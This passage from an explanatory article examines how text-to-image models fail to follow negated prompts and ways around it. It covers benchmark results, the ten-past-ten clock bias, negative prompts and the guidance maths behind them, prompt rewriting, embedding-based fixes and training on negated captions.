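NegT2IBench has no neutral prompt either, as its makers acknowledge, but adding a model's accuracies on the positive and negated prompts gives a partial substitute. Suppose a model ignored the negation and drew a red cup in a share p of its pictures for both "red" and "non-red". It would pass the positive prompt with probability p and the negated one with probability 1 − p, so the two accuracies would add up to 100%, or less if the cup was sometimes missing. A model that always obeyed would reach 200%.

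| One statement in the prompt | Positive | Negated | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% | 118.9% |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% | 115.9% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% | 110.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.9% | 47.5% | 105.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% | 102.7% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% | 101.8% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 63.7% | 31.4% | 95.1% |

The best models clearly respond to negation, but they are much closer to ignoring it than obeying it. Each accuracy could be off by about two points, so the sums for Qwen-Image and FLUX.2-klein are hard to distinguish from 100%.

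The results for colour also suggest that naming a thing draws it into the picture. When the prompt asked for a colour, 85.0% of pictures passed, so at most 15% can have failed because of missing or extra objects. If such mistakes were about as common under negation, the forbidden colour appeared in more than half of the pictures. The benchmark uses ten colours, so if the phrase had no effect, the model should usually have produced another one. But some objects have a usual colour, and without the neutral prompt it's impossible to say how often "a cup" alone would have come out red.

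On both benchmarks, open models usually draw what a negated prompt forbids and rarely follow the prompt cleanly. Negated relations score lowest on T2I-NSI, but relations lose the least accuracy under negation on NegT2IBench, probably because models often get them wrong even when asked for them and so have less accuracy to lose. FLUX.2-klein, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 appear in both benchmarks, the last two in slightly different versions. They rank in that order on T2I-NSI and in the reverse order for accuracy on NegT2IBench's negated prompts. A developer who has to keep lamps out of pictures shouldn't choose a model from either ranking without testing it on similar prompts.

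Neither benchmark covers GPT-Image-2.5 or Nano Banana Pro, the successors of two closed models in T2I-NSI. The nearest results come from *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), which includes prompts that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating its defeat. GPT-Image-2.5 met every requirement in 23.0% of these tasks, compared with 10.1% for GPT-Image-1.5. Nano Banana Pro did so in 27.8%, compared with 5.9% for the original Nano Banana (Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image). Given this progress, the newer models probably handle "without" better too, but these prompts don't test negation.

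### Clocks at ten past ten

A model can also fail to follow an instruction that contains no negation, if it tends strongly enough to draw something else. Watches in advertisements nearly always show 10:10, and so do most of the clocks that image models draw. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) measured this on 52 models with pictures of three clocks in a row. The study included a neutral prompt that gave no time, and all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the resulting pictures.

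Twenty current models also had to show 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The table gives the share of pictures in each case.

| | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time in the prompt | – | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Position of each hand described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Description plus a drawing of the dials | 75% | 2% |

Giving the times in digits clearly changed the pictures, but about two thirds still had at least one wrong clock. Describing the hands carefully worked no better. Three models (Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5) set every clock to 10:10 under all three kinds of text prompt. With the drawing attached, MAI Image 2.5 got all nine of its pictures right. Part of the improvement may come from models copying the drawing's flat, simple dials, which are easier to get right.

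In an earlier trial, six pictures had the requested time written on the dial, for example in the date window, while the hands stayed at 10:10. The request evidently affected the image without changing the position of the hands.

Two AI models read the clocks without knowing the requested times, and they agreed on 96% of the clocks. Nobody has yet checked a sample of those agreed readings by eye. But the differences between image models are too large for reading errors to explain. Two versions of GPT 2.5 drew every requested time correctly from text alone, in nine pictures per prompt and again in 18 on a second platform. Nano Banana Pro, the best image model on GenOlympiad, got none of nine right with digits and three of 18 on the second platform.

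In older models, part of the trouble seems to come from specifying an angle in words. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, found that four open models placed both hands within 6° of the requested time in fewer than 1% of pictures. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on about 10,000 clocks showing nearly every possible time, with 10:10 no more common than other times. The new training pictures alone were not enough to shift the default, and accuracy stayed below 1% when the time was given only as text. When the model received the angles of the hands as numbers, accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on which program read the clocks.

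## Keeping an object or style out of an image

The easiest remedy for the landlady is to leave the word "lamp" out of her prompt and describe what she wants to see, such as "a desk by a window in daylight, with a closed laptop and a vase of tulips". The word then can't cause the model to add a lamp, and the tulips give it something else to put on the desk. To avoid a style, she can describe the one she wants, such as "flat colours and thin ink lines", rather than ask for a picture that isn't in the style of Van Gogh.

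The evidence for this advice is indirect. Gautam and colleagues found that opposites worked better than "no" or "not", most clearly for Qwen-Image, which scored 0.051 with opposites and 0.011 without them. But their category of opposites includes wordings that still name the object, such as "the tiger is absent from the dense jungle clearing", and FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image both left the tiger out of the image. Also, a lamp has no opposite. Leaving out the word "lamp" should help with a model that rarely draws lamps unprompted, but it probably won't be enough for a model that puts one on most desks.

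### Negative prompts

Many image generators have a second text field, the negative prompt, for things the picture should not contain. It works through the guidance setting that strengthens a prompt's effect. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅. Classifier-free guidance then exaggerates the difference:

e = e(∅) + w · (e(c) − e(∅)).

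At w = 1 this is just e(c), and larger values make the prompt count for more. The reason comes from Bayes' rule. If x is the noisy picture, the probability that it fits the prompt, p(c|x), is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x). Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to x gives

∇ log p(c|x) = ∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x).

The noise estimates are proportional to the two gradients on the right, with the sign reversed. Their difference therefore acts as a classifier that recognises the prompt in a picture, although nobody has trained one.

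A negative prompt n takes the place of the empty prompt:

e = e(n) + w · (e(c) − e(n)) = w · e(c) − (w − 1) · e(n).

This pushes towards pictures with a high p(x|c)ʷ / p(x|n)ʷ⁻¹, meaning those that are likely given the main prompt and unlikely given the negative one.

To see the effect on the lamp, consider one number from each estimate, with positive values meaning "more lamp". Suppose "a desk" scores 0.3, the empty prompt 0.2 and "lamp" 0.9, and w is 7.5. The encoder represents "without" weakly, so suppose "a desk without a lamp" scores 0.8.

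| Main prompt | Negative prompt | Calculation | Push towards a lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A desk" | Empty | 0.2 + 7.5 · (0.3 − 0.2) | 0.95 |
| "A desk" | "Lamp" | 0.9 + 7.5 · (0.3 − 0.9) | −3.6 |
| "A desk without a lamp" | Empty | 0.2 + 7.5 · (0.8 − 0.2) | 4.7 |

Guidance magnifies the encoder's error in the last row. The negative prompt avoids this error because the negation comes from the subtraction, so the encoder only has to represent "lamp".

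The negative prompt should contain the bare noun. "No lamp" would also work with this encoder, which gives it a score of 0.8, so the result is −2.95. But if a better encoder gave "no lamp" a score of 0.1, the result would be 0.1 + 7.5 · 0.2 = 1.6, a stronger push towards a lamp than with no negative prompt.

### When negative prompts fail

Negative prompts don't work with every system or setting. At w = 1, the negative prompt drops out of the formula, and models distilled to produce a picture in a few steps, such as FLUX.1-schnell, normally run without the second estimate. Image generators inside chat assistants such as ChatGPT usually take ordinary messages and have no separate field for a negative prompt, so typing "negative prompt: lamp" may just add the word "lamp" to the request.

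Where a negative prompt field exists, using it can damage the rest of the picture, because the subtraction applies to everything the network associates with lamps. Suppose another number measures the push towards a desk, and it is 0.8 for "a desk", 0.1 for the empty prompt and 0.5 for "lamp", since lamps often stand on desks. The final push towards a desk is then 5.35 with an empty negative prompt and only 2.75 with "lamp".

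Timing also affects whether a negative prompt works. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, using Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps per picture. In one example, the word "glasses" was linked to a woman's face within the first four steps when it was in the main prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. The two prompts affect each other only through the shared picture, so the negative prompt can't target the face until the main prompt has produced one. In a failed attempt to remove an object, the negative prompt reached the right place only at step 8, when the object was nearly complete.

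Applying the negative prompt only in the early steps can also produce the unwanted object. When Ban and colleagues used "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps, glasses appeared in a picture that had none without it. They argue that subtracting glasses from a plain area leaves a glasses-shaped pattern, which the network tends to complete. The negative prompt cancels this tendency while it is active, but if it stops early, the glasses remain. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) uses the same effect deliberately to get less conventional pictures.

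Ban and colleagues therefore recommend applying the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15. They tested this on 1,000 captions from each of six datasets, trying to remove objects that had appeared in the first version of each picture.

| | Applied at every step | Applied at steps 5 to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Object removed, according to GPT-4V | 63.5% | 54.2% |
| Object removed, according to people | 80.4% | 65.1% |

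(The caption of the paper's table swaps these columns, as its own ratios show.) The shorter schedule removed fewer objects but changed less of the scene. People judged its picture closer to the original in 88.5% of comparisons, and GPT-4V did in 82.8%. Even when applied at every step, the negative prompt often left the object in place. The landlady might start with the full schedule and shorten it only if her desk changes too much. Ban and colleagues used a 2022 model, so the best steps may differ for hers.

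### Letting a language model rewrite the prompt

If users keep typing "without", a language model can reword their requests, for example by splitting each one into a main prompt and a negative prompt. *SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) describes earlier systems in which the language model does this and also plans the picture's layout before Stable Diffusion draws it.

If the generator has no negative prompt, the language model can describe the scene without the object. *Negation without Confusion* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes instructions for this as part of a larger method. The language model must keep the scene and avoid naming the unwanted thing or using words like "without", "no", "missing" and "lacks". For a bakery without bread, one result was a counter with "neatly arranged empty display racks". For a shoe without laces, it was a slip-on shoe.

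This turns the image constraint into a word ban, which is much easier to check. A program can search the new prompt for "lamp" and its variants before sending it to the generator. It still has to check the picture, because the rewrite might describe "a cosy evening desk", which suggests a lamp without naming one. The language model may also add unwanted details, so the landlady should see the new prompt.

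### Choosing or editing a picture

If the prompt can't reliably keep the lamp out, the landlady can generate several pictures and pick one without it. If each picture independently has a 60% chance of containing a lamp, the chance that at least one of four pictures has no lamp is 87% (1 − 0.6⁴). If each picture has a 95% chance of containing a lamp, the chance of getting at least one without it falls to 19%.

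She can also use inpainting to remove the lamp from a picture she likes. She marks an area, and a program fills it to match the surroundings. Some newer tools find the object from a written instruction. The rest of the picture can stay as it was, which a negative prompt doesn't guarantee. The program may fill the gap with another lamp, or leave the lamp's shadow and light on the desk, so she should check beyond the marked area. Inpainting is less useful for removing a style, which usually covers the whole picture.

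### Changing the text representation

Developers who can alter a generator can also correct the numbers that its text encoder produces. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues argue that a single point can't properly represent "not a cat", because the phrase allows dogs, apples and everything else. Their method, SpaceVLM, starts from a region of acceptable meanings and uses the direction of its centre.

A language model splits "a desk but not a lamp" into two positive phrases, and CLIP turns each into a vector of length 1. Call these a for the desk and n for the lamp, with an angle θ between them. A similarity threshold t sets how far each concept extends, through an angle α = arccos(t). The region close to a but outside the area around n has its centre in the direction

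d = [sin(α + θ/2) · a − sin(α − θ/2) · n] / sin θ.

One equation in the paper has a plus sign before the second term, but the pseudocode has the correct minus. If a and n have a similarity of 0.8 and t is 0.9, d is about 1.16a − 0.21n. Its similarity to the lamp falls from 0.80 to 0.72, while its similarity to the desk is still 0.99. Like a negative prompt, the formula adds more of what the user wants and subtracts some of what they don't. But it can add a little of the unwanted concept when the two phrases are unrelated, because at t = 0.9 the second term changes sign if their similarity is below 0.62.

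Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues tested the method on 107 negated prompts with GALIP, an older type of image generator that doesn't use diffusion. They used the language model Gemma 3 to judge the pictures. The table also includes three versions of CLIP with extra training on negated captions. SpaceVLM coauthors Alhamoud and Ghassemi had helped make one of them, CLIP-NegFull.

| Text encoder | Wanted thing present | Unwanted thing absent | Both | Both, with SpaceVLM |
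|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.3% | 28.5% | 27.3% | 59.7% |
| CLIP-NegFull | 98.1% | 40.7% | 39.7% | 61.8% |
| NegationCLIP | 98.8% | 45.2% | 44.5% | 58.6% |
| ConCLIP | 27.7% | 68.3% | 11.0% | 48.2% |

The paper's claimed accuracy gain of up to 37% is in percentage points and comes from ConCLIP, the weakest encoder. Ordinary CLIP gained 32 points, but about four in ten pictures still failed. Prompts without negation are unaffected because the method changes only negated ones. The main limitation is that GALIP uses one vector for the whole prompt, whereas generators like Stable Diffusion use one for each token. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues leave extending the method to those generators for future work.

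### Decomposing the embedding

DeRO, the method that Park, Singh and colleagues built around their rewriting instructions, works with diffusion models. For "a bakery without bread", a language model writes one set of descriptions full of bread and another set describing bakeries without it. The text encoder turns each description into a list of numbers called an embedding. DeRO then averages each set's embeddings and uses singular value decomposition to find the main direction in which they vary.

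Let S(x) be the point nearest to x on the line through the bread-free average in that set's main direction, and B(x) the corresponding point for the bread set. If x is the embedding of the original prompt, DeRO replaces it with

x_new = [S(x) − B(S(x))] + S(x − B(x)).

The first part removes bread from a bread-free version of the prompt. The second is meant to restore details of style that this removal loses. Multiplying out the algorithm as the paper prints it gives

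x_new = 2m_S − m_B + k_S · v_S − k_B · v_B,

where m_S and m_B are the averages of the bread-free and bread sets, and v_S and v_B are their main directions. The first two terms have the same form as a negative prompt at w = 2. The original prompt affects only the numbers k_S and k_B, so nearly everything else comes from the language model's descriptions. It would therefore be useful to know how well the generator does when it simply gets one of the bread-free descriptions as its prompt. The main comparison doesn't include this.

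The comparison includes NAG, which applies negative guidance inside the network's attention layers. The researchers used 480 prompts and scored the images with TIFA, which has a model answer questions about each image to check whether it matches its prompt. The table shows results for FLUX.1.

| Word in the prompt | FLUX.1 alone | With NAG | With DeRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| "without" | 0.250 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
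| "no" | 0.762 | 0.942 | 0.802 |
| "empty" | 0.450 | 0.820 | 0.951 |
| "missing" | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.765 |
| Average, including "nothing" and "nobody" | 0.661 | 0.826 | 0.842 |

DeRO's lead over NAG is small and depends on which negative word the prompt uses. For "without", the two tied. DeRO did slightly better on two automatic measures of image quality. It raised the average TIFA score by 0.135 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but by only 0.042 on SDXL.

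People preferred DeRO more clearly. For 12 prompts about objects, 32 volunteers each ranked pictures from FLUX.1 alone, NAG and DeRO. On how well the pictures matched the prompt, FLUX.1 alone scored 0.115, NAG 0.347 and DeRO 0.536, and the differences between DeRO and the others were statistically significant. The paper says a first place earned 1 point and a second place 0.5, so the three scores should add up to 1.5. They add up to about 1, so they are probably shares of all the points. The rankings don't show how often the top-ranked picture still contained the forbidden object.

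For styles, the volunteers compared DeRO with Erasing, which changes the model's weights to remove an artist's style. DeRO scored 0.609 and Erasing 0.265. Changing the weights can also affect other prompts, so Erasing is better suited to a developer who never wants the style to appear than to a user who wants to avoid it once.

DeRO depends heavily on the descriptions. In a separate test, TIFA scores ranged from 0.503 to 0.711 depending on which language model wrote the descriptions and how the researchers prompted it and selected the results. The method added about 2% to FLUX.1's running time, but this figure apparently leaves out the time to write the descriptions. Park, Singh and colleagues haven't yet extended DeRO to negated relations.

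### Training on negation

Training could make these repairs unnecessary, and researchers have mostly tried training the text encoder. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* describes a dataset with about 30 million captions that mention absent objects, three for each picture. *TNG-CLIP* (2025) instead generates negated captions during training. It matches each picture with the most similar picture in the same batch and uses that picture's caption to write the negated caption. The paper reports that this also improves image generation.

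The results for ordinary content are mixed. In the SpaceVLM test, images made with CLIP-NegFull and NegationCLIP left out more unwanted things than images made with CLIP, and included the wanted ones just as often. Images made with ConCLIP left out the most, but only 27.7% of them included the wanted thing. The image generator, GALIP, was trained with the original CLIP, so part of ConCLIP's failure may come from a mismatch between the two networks.

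Park and colleagues trained an encoder called NegationCLIP and put it into Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL without retraining the image networks. Both models' negation scores rose by more than 0.15, but SDXL did slightly worse on ordinary prompts. Elfatairy and colleagues used the same encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found almost no gain on negated qualities and relations. They conclude that handling negation better will probably require training or conditioning on examples that contain it.

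Reinforcement learning could provide such training by rewarding the absence of an object. The reward would also have to require the desk, or a blank picture would earn it. The detectors that Elfatairy and colleagues used take only 0.78 seconds per picture, which might be fast enough for training, but the developer would then need a different test to judge the result. That test should include "a desk with a lamp", because a model trained to leave out lamps may stop drawing them even when asked.
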